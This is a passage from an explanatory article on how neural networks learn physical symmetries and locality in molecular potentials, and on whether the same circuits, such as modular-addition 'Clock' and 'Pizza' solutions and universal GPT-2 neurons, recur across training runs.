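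The researchers trained the model on four million structures from Open Molecules 2025, a large collection of DFT results. In the first stage, the model learned to predict positions, energies and forces as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model predicts text. In the second, it learned to predict exact energies and forces. The researchers rotated the training molecules at random in both stages, and the second-stage model was equivariant to atom order by design. Because the model had this help with rotation and reordering, locality was the main structure it had to find without help.

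Kreiman and colleagues then plotted attention against the distance r between atoms. In early layers, attention fell roughly as 1/r², like the force between two electric charges. In later layers, it fell roughly as 1/r, like the charges' potential energy. Attention in the early layers dropped off at about 6 to 12 Å, where engineers usually set the cutoff. Beyond about 20 Å the curves flattened, probably because few pairs of atoms in the data are that far apart.

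The learned range was more flexible than a cutoff. In early layers, the radius containing 90% of an atom's attention was almost the same for crowded and isolated atoms, and it matched the range over which DFT shows atoms sharing electrons. In later layers, this radius was larger for isolated atoms and followed the range of electrostatic forces.

The power laws describe averages over many heads, and some heads behaved differently. One attended almost only to the nearest atom, another attended most to atoms about 5 Å away, and a third attended more to atoms farther away. The average may therefore look like a law of physics even though no single head follows it. Attention shows only where a head takes information from, so these curves can't establish that the model computes electrostatic forces. To test whether the model relies on the locality it learned, researchers could block attention within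 or beyond 12 Å and measure how much its predictions worsen.

### Energies with a known law

A further experiment by Kreiman and colleagues gives better evidence that the data shape the attention. They kept the real molecular structures but replaced the energies with an artificial sum over all pairs of atoms:

E = Σ 1/rᵢⱼ^α

Here rᵢⱼ is the distance between two atoms, and the researchers set α to 1, 2 or 4. They trained a transformer on each version and fitted a power law to its attention. The fitted exponent rose with the true one (squared correlation R² = 0.98). The fitted values were far from the true ones when the models were small and had little data. They came closer as the models and datasets grew, but remained slightly too low, especially for the larger exponents. Kreiman and colleagues suggest that distant pairs were too rare for the model to learn how steeply their influence should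 fall with distance.

Because only the energies changed, they must have caused the difference in attention, much as adding the letter W to photographs changed what a denoising network used. The comparison with real molecules is loose, however. Attention in the artificial task followed the law for energy, whereas attention in early layers on real molecules resembled the law for force. Real atoms also both attract and repel one another, while the artificial energies have only one sign.

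Kreiman and colleagues also show how attention could produce such a law. With suitable queries and keys, a head's score is −σr², much like the scores that turn heads into parts of a convolution. After softmax, its attention is proportional to exp(−σr²), a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on σ. Adding up curves of many widths can give a power law, because

∫₀^∞ exp(−r²t) dt = 1/r²

A layer with several heads can approximate this integral by a weighted sum. Like the construction for convolutions, this shows only that suitable weights exist.

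To test rotation, the researchers compared the forces predicted for a rotated molecule with those predicted for the original molecule, rotated by the same amount. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the match is close but not exact. They also added position codes to give the atoms an artificial order. Shuffling the atoms then changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) on average, or under 5% of the model's error, so the model had learned to nearly ignore the order.

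### Two measures of symmetry

Cosine similarity ignores changes in the size of the forces, and it can't show how the layers inside a model handle rotation. Domina and colleagues use two measures that address these problems:

- The equivariance error measures inconsistency in the output. The researchers turn a structure in many directions, turn each prediction back and calculate the spread. If a model gives energies of 10 and 12 for two orientations, for example, the spread around the average is 1. It is zero only for an exactly equivariant model.
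- The character projection measures what kinds of signal a layer contains. It divides the layer's activity according to how it changes when the structure turns, much as one can divide a sound into frequencies. A signal of angular order 0 stays the same, one of order 1 behaves like an arrow, and higher orders vary faster with direction. It also separates signals by how they respond to a mirror reflection.

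They applied both to the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which has more built-in structure than Kreiman and colleagues' model. PET has a cutoff, which makes it local, and it uses relative positions, so shifts don't affect it. The order of the atoms doesn't affect it either. Within each atom's neighbourhood, a transformer processes the connections to nearby atoms. The model learns to handle rotations and reflections from transformed training examples.

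For each test structure, Domina and colleagues divided the equivariance error by the total prediction error. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. PET predicted the forces and stress directly, which makes symmetry harder to achieve than deriving them from the energy does. Perfect symmetry would reduce the total error by less than these percentages. If the equivariance error were independent of the other errors, their squares would add, so removing an equivariance error 31% as large as the total would reduce the total by only about 5%.

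The symmetries of the outputs appeared at different times. For about 20 epochs (passes through the training data), even the predicted forces were mostly of order 0, as if they had no direction. They then abruptly became order 1, which is correct for forces. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 epochs.

Even the last layer before the trained model's output contained a substantial share of signals with the wrong symmetry for the predicted quantity. The final weighted sum filtered most of them out. PET had therefore learned to handle rotation in its outputs, but its layers didn't sort signals by symmetry as an equivariant network's layers do. Recalculating only the final weights to favour equivariance brought modest improvements for most outputs. For one part of the stress, it halved the equivariance error while increasing the prediction error by less than 1%.

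### Symmetries that arrive late or never

PET's internal signals had little content that was sensitive to reflection or of high angular order, so Domina and colleagues tested targets that need such content.

The first target was a sum of signed volumes, calculated from the atoms of a small molecule with hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine around a carbon atom. A signed volume is the volume of a box whose edges are given by three arrows, with a plus or minus sign that flips when the arrows are mirrored. For the arrows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) the value is 1, and reversing the first gives −1. The dataset contained 1,000 slightly distorted versions of the molecule in different orientations.

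For about 120 epochs, PET made almost no progress even on its training data, unlike the transformers that learned the hierarchical rule for questions long after fitting their training examples. Mirror-sensitive signals then appeared in several layers at once, and both the prediction error and the equivariance error fell steeply. Domina and colleagues attribute the delay to the target calculation, which requires combining at least three directions. Until the model begins to combine them, the relevant signals are too weak to guide training.

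The second target was the part of the electron density around each atom that has angular order 8, which varies very finely with direction. Standard PET failed to learn it in 2,000 epochs and ended up predicting zero everywhere. Its equivariance error fell meanwhile, because zero stays zero under any rotation. A low equivariance error is therefore meaningful only for a model that also predicts the target well.

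PET normally receives only distances and directions, which have angular orders 0 and 1. Domina and colleagues replaced them with inputs that also contained higher orders. Inputs up to order 2 did not help, but the model learned the target with inputs up to order 4 or 8. A two-dimensional analogy suggests why order 4 could be enough. A network that receives cos 4θ can compute cos 8θ with a single squaring, as 2(cos 4θ)² − 1, while a network that receives only cos θ has to build a polynomial of degree 8.

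This remedy adds very little structure. It makes fine angular patterns available at the start and adds hardly any computation, but it does not force the output to be equivariant. It may also be unnecessary for more natural tasks. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET on targets that included every angular order from 0 upwards. The richer inputs made little difference, although none of these targets went beyond order 6.

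Equivariant networks can also fail on fine angular targets. The computation they need rises steeply with angular order, so designers usually limit the order. Abbott and colleagues compared PET with MACE, a widely used equivariant network, on an electronic property of gold with components up to order 6. MACE networks with a low limit could not fit the highest orders. They fitted some intermediate orders, but in new structures they often predicted these no better than a guess of zero would. PET models with similar numbers of weights learned all the orders, although the smallest model needed a separate output module for each order. MACE also succeeded when its limit was at least as high as the target's order, but it was slower than PET.

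### The certification of 64 potentials

Unconstrained models scored very poorly on symmetry in a much broader comparison from October 2026. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) evaluates 64 trained potentials with 14 tests that need no DFT results. Each test checks a property that exact physics guarantees, such as energy staying the same after a rotation.

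For the rotation test, they turned a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways and measured the average changes in energy, ΔE, and in the forces after turning them back, ΔF. The score is

score = exp(−(ΔE / 1 meV + ΔF / 1 meV per Å))

If both changes are 0.1 in these units, the score is exp(−0.2), or 0.82. If both are 1, it is 0.14, and if both are 4, it is 0.0003. A change of 4 meV in the energy of the whole cluster is only about 0.3 meV per atom. The reported score is the average over clusters of ten different elements.

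MACE and most other potentials with built-in equivariance scored above 0.98. PET and two other unconstrained families, ORB and AllScAIP, scored about 0.000. The test separates exact from approximate symmetry very well, but scores near zero don't distinguish a small symmetry error from a large one. Suppose a model's energy error is 118 meV, the average for Kreiman and colleagues' largest model, and its symmetry error is a tenth of that. The symmetry error in its energy alone would put its score below 0.00001.

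The test structure may also put PET at a disadvantage, because the larger of the two PET models learned from databases of materials and a cluster of 13 atoms in empty space is probably unfamiliar to it. Only 14 of the 64 potentials, all from the MACE and DPA families, could calculate with 64-bit numbers, and Hänseroth and Dreßler caution that rounding lowers the others' scores on the most sensitive tests. Two versions of EquiformerV2, a network designed to be equivariant, scored only 0.05 and 0.02, so a score near zero does not always mean that the designers left the symmetry out.

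The overall ranking uses the geometric mean of the scores, so a single failure can greatly lower a model's overall score. A model with thirteen perfect scores and one of 10⁻¹², the lowest value allowed, would get 0.14 overall. The larger PET model has an overall score of 0.11, while the ordinary average of its scores is 0.75.

The tests also show that training did a poor job of teaching potentials to predict forces that match the slope of the energy. Potentials that predict forces directly scored at most 0.21 on a test of this match. ORB-v3 comes in two versions with the same main network, and the one that calculates forces from the energy scored 0.82, compared with 0.21 for the one that predicts them directly. PET scored above 0.99 because both tested versions derive forces from the energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler don't advise against any whole class of architecture, since direct forces may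 be acceptable despite their flaws when speed matters most.

### When symmetry errors affect a simulation

A model can fail a strict test of symmetry and still give the right physical results. Langer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* by simulating water as a gas, liquid and solid with an approximately rotation-invariant potential. According to Domina and colleagues, earlier results showed that PET gave stable simulations of liquids and solids, with symmetry errors that were negligible compared with its other errors. Bigi and colleagues write that giving the structure a new random orientation at every step can also keep the errors from accumulating in one direction, with almost no extra computation.

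Abbott and colleagues studied how symmetry errors affect measurable quantities. They used PET to predict infrared and Raman spectra, which depend on how a molecule responds to light as it vibrates, for 7,184 molecules. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with DFT, the average scores were between 0.994 and 0.997. The score for one molecule, 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline, varied from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on its orientation. Averaging the prediction over all orientations removed the variation but didn't bring the spectrum closer to DFT. Most other badly predicted spectra didn't improve much either, and the failures were concentrated in kinds of molecule that were rare in the training data. Abbott and colleagues conclude that the symmetry errors probably resulted from unfamiliar chemistry and didn't cause the wrong spectra.

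Bigi and colleagues found a case in which a tiny symmetry error changed the result. They used PET to relax a titanium crystal, which means moving the atoms until the energy stops falling. The crystal started in a body-centred cubic arrangement, which is unstable at low temperature even though the forces cancel exactly. An exactly equivariant model leaves the crystal there, but PET introduced a small false stress that caused it to settle into a very different arrangement.

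The final state was at least locally stable, so the error led to a more realistic structure. But the error would mislead a researcher who wanted to study the original structure, or software that uses the crystal's symmetry to choose its next calculation. Averaging over rotations and reflections only delayed the change, but removing the parts of the force and stress that break the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

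This also happened, usually in a milder form, when Bigi and colleagues relaxed 256,963 other structures. With a tolerance of 0.01 Å for recognising a symmetry, 70% of the final structures still had their original symmetry when PET derived the forces from the energy, compared with 16% when it predicted the forces directly. With a tolerance of 0.1 Å, the shares rose to 88% and 81%, so most of the lost symmetries had been broken only by small distortions.

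Built-in symmetry doesn't guarantee a stable simulation either. Hänseroth and Dreßler trained a MACE model further on 572 calculations for a single material. It passed the rotation test almost perfectly and had the lowest force error of the three versions they made. But when they used it to simulate a related sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation failed at step 140. The model had scored 0.04 overall in the certification because it did poorly on other tests, such as whether the interaction among three atoms fades with distance. Those tests were more useful than the rotation test for predicting trouble in a simulation.

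### Does equivariance matter more at scale?

If unconstrained models lose only a little accuracy to imperfect symmetry, larger models and more data might remove the remaining gap. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found the opposite. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025 and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget of computation C:

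loss = F / C^γ

The exponent γ sets how quickly the loss falls as computation increases. With γ = 0.14, ten times as much computation divides the loss by 10^0.14 ≈ 1.38, a reduction of 28%.

| Network | Geometric information it processes | γ | Reduction in loss from 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained message passing | Raw relative positions | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant arrows | 0.17 | 33% |
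| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Equivariant signals of higher angular order | 0.40 | 60% |

In a message-passing network, each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. The advantage of the last two networks grows with the compute budget, unlike in the rigid-body experiments, where equivariance roughly halved the loss at every budget. The four networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of counting operations.

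Training the unconstrained network on five rotated copies of each molecule, as well as the original, did not improve its exponent. Training took about six times as much computation, so the network needed more computation to reach the same loss. Averaging predictions over rotations at test time lowered the loss by a constant factor but did not change the exponent. In a separate experiment with 1% of the data and 100 epochs, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the usual curve, but eSEN's advantage still grew.

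But exact symmetry can't explain the whole pattern. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotation symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. The step in exponent from the unconstrained network to EGNN is the smallest in the table. eSEN's exponent also improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised its highest angular order from 2 to 4, though both versions respect rotation. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from richer geometric information. This fits the PET result, where better inputs fixed the failure on the order-8 target without an equivariance constraint.

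Kreiman and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about unconstrained models. They trained a transformer with a billion weights and compared it with a 6-million-weight version of eSEN trained on the same data with about the same amount of computation.

| Measure | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error | 118 meV | 130 meV |
| Force error | 18.4 meV per Å | 13.0 meV per Å |
| Time to process 100 atoms | 17.2 ms | 26.3 ms |

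The transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. Simulations use forces to move the atoms, so "competitive" is fair only if energy accuracy and speed matter a lot. Kreiman and colleagues also simulated ten molecules, and the transformer matched the distances between atoms from a larger reference model more closely than eSEN did. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the reference is itself a machine-learned potential.

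The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how fast models improve, while Kreiman and colleagues compared two models at one compute budget. A transformer could match eSEN at that budget and still fall behind at larger ones. Kreiman and colleagues found that their transformers improved predictably up to a billion weights, but they didn't fit the same kind of curve for eSEN. They also used an existing eSEN model, and an eSEN model of a different size might have made better use of the same computation.

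Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out a plain transformer because training became unstable when they scaled it up, so their only unconstrained network was a basic message-passing one. Such networks got worse as they added layers, whereas the equivariant ones kept improving up to about 12 to 16 layers. A low exponent for this network may therefore reflect a weakness of its design as well as the missing symmetry.

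The training also differed:

| | Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Kreiman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34 million neutral molecules | 4 million structures, some of them charged |
| Passes through the data | 1 in the main experiments | 10 in the first stage, up to 60 in the second |
| Pretraining | None | Predicting positions, energies and forces as tokens |
| Largest model | As wide as one graphics processor's memory allowed | About 1 billion weights |

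Repeated passes with random rotations give an unconstrained model more chances to learn rotational symmetry. The first stage may also have taught the transformer useful geometry before it had to predict exact forces. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that their results are not directly comparable with those for ORB, which has its own pretraining stage.

Results from PET suggest that a better unconstrained design can keep up with constrained ones at larger scales. Bigi and colleagues trained a version with 730 million weights on three databases of materials. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, and it better predicted properties that depend on atomic vibrations. These results used predictions averaged over rotations, though the averaging significantly affected only the relaxed structures.

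A smaller PET model, trained on molecules, had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of a test set and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many epochs as eSEN, but Bigi and colleagues estimate from the models' speeds that the total computation was similar. PET still has built-in locality and two of the symmetries, so these results are stronger evidence for leaving out rotational symmetry than for leaving out all the physics. To settle the question of scale, researchers would have to train PET, a plain transformer and eSEN over a wide range of budgets, using the same data and pretraining.

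## How far the same structure recurs across training runs

Two training runs with the same architecture and dataset can still differ in their random seed. A researcher who finds a structure in one trained network therefore has to check whether it appears in every run, whether it takes the same form each time, and whether it accounts for most of what the model does. Induction heads, for example, formed in all the multi-layer models that Olsson and colleagues examined, but contributed little to few-shot learning in the larger ones. In the grammar tests, networks learned the hierarchical rule with some seeds and the linear rule with others.

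### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Their examples came from image classifiers. Four convolutional networks with different designs all had neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and neurons that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine detail.

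Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can respond to the same pictures for different reasons, for example if one detects fur and the other a dog's body. To establish universality, researchers would have to work out what several features are, show that they form in many models, and show that the weights between them have the same structure. The hypothesis would fail if well-understood features and circuits regularly had no counterpart in other models trained on similar data. Confirming or refuting it requires knowing exactly what a circuit computes, which is much easier to work out when the network does arithmetic than when it processes photographs.

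### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. If the numbers lie around a circle, adding 3 means rotating by 90 degrees. Starting from 10, at 300 degrees, this gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, where 1 is.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Nothing in the architecture puts the numbers in a circle, but the trained network placed them on several. On circle k, the number a has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network combines the angles of a and b with the standard identities for sums, such as

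cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Every term equals 1 when c is correct. With only the circle k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998, so the two scores would be hard to distinguish. This network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2, because a step of one is a large rotation on each of these circles.

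Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The circles therefore account for nearly all of this network's performance.

### Memorising before generalising

The network answered its training examples correctly almost from the start, but it did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delay grokking. Nanda and colleagues looked behind it with two measures. One is the loss when the output contains only the five key frequencies, and the other is the loss on the training examples when the output lacks them. Together they divide training into three phases:

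1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorises the training pairs and makes no use of the key frequencies.
2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the circle circuit grows and gradually takes over the training examples, while the test loss stays high.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, removes the memorised solution, and the test loss drops suddenly.

The circuit is in place well before test accuracy jumps. Networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation did not generalise late, and networks given enough training data generalised without delay.

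Training runs vary more in when the network generalises than in the structure it learns. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) moved layer normalisation to different places in the same kind of transformer and trained each version with five seeds. The network generalised soonest when they normalised only the input to the fully connected layer. All the main versions ended with periodic number codes like those Nanda and colleagues found, but a version that normalised only the inputs to the queries and keys had not generalised after 10,000 epochs. A very different kind of network can also reach a similar solution. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports delayed generalisation and periodic features in a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images.

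### The same answers from a midpoint

Rotation requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 with constant attention weights, which make this multiplication impossible. The networks still reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues call the rotation method the Clock and the method they found in these networks the Pizza.

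The Pizza uses the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. ReLU units can approximate the doubling because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

This method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The weakness is visible in the scores:

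- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several circles helps because numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

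Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with different mixtures of constant and learned attention. Those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the Clock and those with mostly constant attention the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to favour the Clock.

Many networks with perfect accuracy fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have had imperfect circles.

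### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They sorted neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. Before its activation function, a typical neuron in the first fully connected layer computes approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ determine which values of a and b raise it most. If φ = ψ, this equals

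(cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

The two brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is twice their midpoint. All the neurons in such a group therefore work from the midpoint, as the Pizza does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found midpoints in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both that network and the published Pizza network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, φ and ψ were usually nearly equal whether attention was constant or learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

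This result weakens the best-known counterexample to universality, but the networks still differ. It concerns what enters the neurons, and Zhong and colleagues had also found a difference in the networks' outputs. The correct answer's score depended strongly on the gap between a and b in their Pizza network, and much less in their Clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives a and b side by side instead of added together. Its neurons had unrelated values of φ and ψ, so each group represented both points separately. They count this as another version of the same structure because the midpoint is a simple projection of the two points, but a broader definition of "the same" also makes universality easier to satisfy.

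An even more abstract description covers more networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the solutions to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though without a sharp boundary, and only the correct answer fits all the frequencies well. They found this pattern in transformers and fully connected networks with one to four layers. They also prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Which frequencies a network uses, and how it combines them, can still vary.

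### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

A structure can also seem missing because researchers looked for it with the wrong tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition. Earlier studies had found nearly every frequency in such networks, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition.

A network can multiply modulo a prime by adding exponents on a circle, because every number except zero is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5. This matches 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found only a few frequencies in the same networks, and the neurons fell into clear groups. The earlier conclusion came from analysing the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition.

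### One family, different members

Both operations are examples of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups. In one, the elements are the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and the network must find the result of doing two shuffles in a row.

A representation of a group is a set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's elements combine. For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues propose that the networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with each possible answer. The shuffles have six basic representations that carry information, and a network can use any selection of them that distinguishes all the shuffles.

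Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned two representations. "Sign" is a single number that indicates whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and "standard" uses 4 × 4 matrices. Some networks learned other representations or more than two, but none learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. The order in which they learned them also varied. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because the networks share a family of solutions but differ in which members they use. Under strong universality, every network would contain the same features and circuits.

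How often a structure recurs is also a poor guide to how much a network relies on it. The sign representation formed early and consistently across seeds. But in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, removing the sign representation's product from the hidden layer raised the loss only from 0.000002 to 0.0009. Removing the standard representation's product raised it to 7.55, much worse than the 4.8 that comes from guessing uniformly among the 120 shuffles.

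Even the shared algorithm is in dispute. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and others trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions and found that the circuits did not multiply matrices but sorted the shuffles into subsets called cosets. One coset might contain all the shuffles that move the third object to first place. Chughtai and colleagues had supported the matrix account with evidence from the weights and with interventions, so even careful tests may not show which steps a network follows. McCracken and colleagues regard the coset circuits as close relatives of those they found in modular addition. If they are right, there is still a common pattern at a more abstract level.

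### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Nobody knows the complete algorithm of a language model, so researchers have to compare its parts statistically. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and looked for its closest match in each of the other copies. The score for a neuron is

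excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

Gurnee and colleagues scored each neuron by taking the average correlation of its best matches in other training runs and subtracting a baseline. To get the baseline, they randomly mixed the neurons of each layer before looking for a match. Subtracting it corrects for the correlation that any combination of neurons would produce. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the mixed layers give 0.2, its score is 0.6. They counted a neuron as universal if it scored above 0.5.

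In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the arbitrary threshold of 0.5 for being counted as universal. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small.

The neurons that did recur were often easy to interpret. Many respond to one word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text or to a topic such as medicine. A few control other parts of the model. One makes the model's predictions less certain without changing their order much, and others can effectively switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the start of the text.

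The models may have more in common than the small share of matching neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and two models could contain the same features but divide them among their neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. They found more agreement in how the models organise their layers. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens became more common after about the middle of the network. In the last layers, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights had largely the same pattern.

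The matching, or "universal", neurons may also matter more than their number suggests. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. Between 100,000 and 300,000 updates, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of those that had formed remained universal at later checkpoints. Switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer, while switching off all the others had little effect.

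Taken literally, the last result means that the model can lose about 94% of the neurons in its fully connected layers with almost no harm. This is surprising enough to need replication, especially since the effect of the universal neurons was so concentrated in one layer. Nandan and colleagues also matched neurons between pairs of models, which is an easier test to pass than requiring a high average over four models, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

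### Ten seeds at each size

Five copies of a model are too few to measure how often an unusual run occurs. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving it ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The researchers compared the models' task performance, internal representations and course of training, and found that all three were largely stable across runs, with some exceptions.

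This is good evidence that a second run of the same recipe will usually give a similar model, at least up to this size, but weaker evidence that the two models will have similar circuits. The arithmetic networks all reached perfect accuracy too, and their differences appeared only when researchers worked out how each one computed its answers. Larger models are harder to check this way because each additional seed requires another complete pretraining run.

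### Convergence and fracture

Two broader hypotheses make nearly opposite predictions about what better models will contain. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. They reason that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, and that larger models are more likely to find the ones that support many.

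To test this, Huh and colleagues took an input, found its nearest neighbours in one model's internal vectors, and counted how many were also its neighbours in another model. Vision models that were good at many tasks agreed with one another more than weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models when given captions of the same pictures. But the highest agreement between language and vision models was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot or a little.

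This measure ignores how a model arrives at its vectors. Two networks can place the numbers on the same circles and still process them differently afterwards, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Chughtai and colleagues doubt more generally that similarity measures capture what researchers want to know, because networks may learn similar features in different ways.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* proposes the opposing hypothesis, that ordinary training fractures a model's internal structure. Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Both kinds of network produced almost identical pictures. However,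 changing one weight in a Picbreeder network often altered a meaningful part of the picture, such as the skull's mouth, while changes in the trained networks distorted the picture in less orderly ways.

The comparison is weak evidence about large models, because a network that draws only one picture gains little from learning reusable parts, whereas a language model has to handle billions of different sentences. Modular addition also shows that gradient descent does not always produce a tangle. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, a single frequency explained most of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons. GPT-2 fits the fracture hypothesis somewhat better. Gurnee and colleagues found many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate one another, although few had nearly identical weights, so they may differ on rarer inputs.

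Both hypotheses could be partly right. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks through a linear layer with little loss of accuracy. They also cite a study in which networks shared the same low-dimensional spaces but divided them differently among their neurons. Models could therefore become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, while the parts that compute this remain scattered and differ from run to run. Researchers could test this directly on the ten seeds of PolyPythias by measuring the agreement between neighbours and between circuits in the same models, and checking whether the two rise together with model size.

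## Whether interpretability should look for structure or build it in

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. If equally accurate networks can contain different circuits, researchers may need a new explanation for every model. The alternative is to restrict the architecture or the training so that every run produces a network people can understand. Such a restriction is an inductive bias too, but designers choose it to make the network easier to study rather than more accurate.

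### The case for looking

Studying a finished model doesn't change it, so looking for structure this way doesn't reduce performance. Learned structure also fits the data. In ConViT, the vision transformer that starts out like a convolution, training made the heads in several layers practically ignore position. Fixing those layers as convolutions would have ruled out the solution that training reached. Trained networks can also contain methods that few people would have designed, such as adding two numbers by finding the midpoint of two points on a circle.

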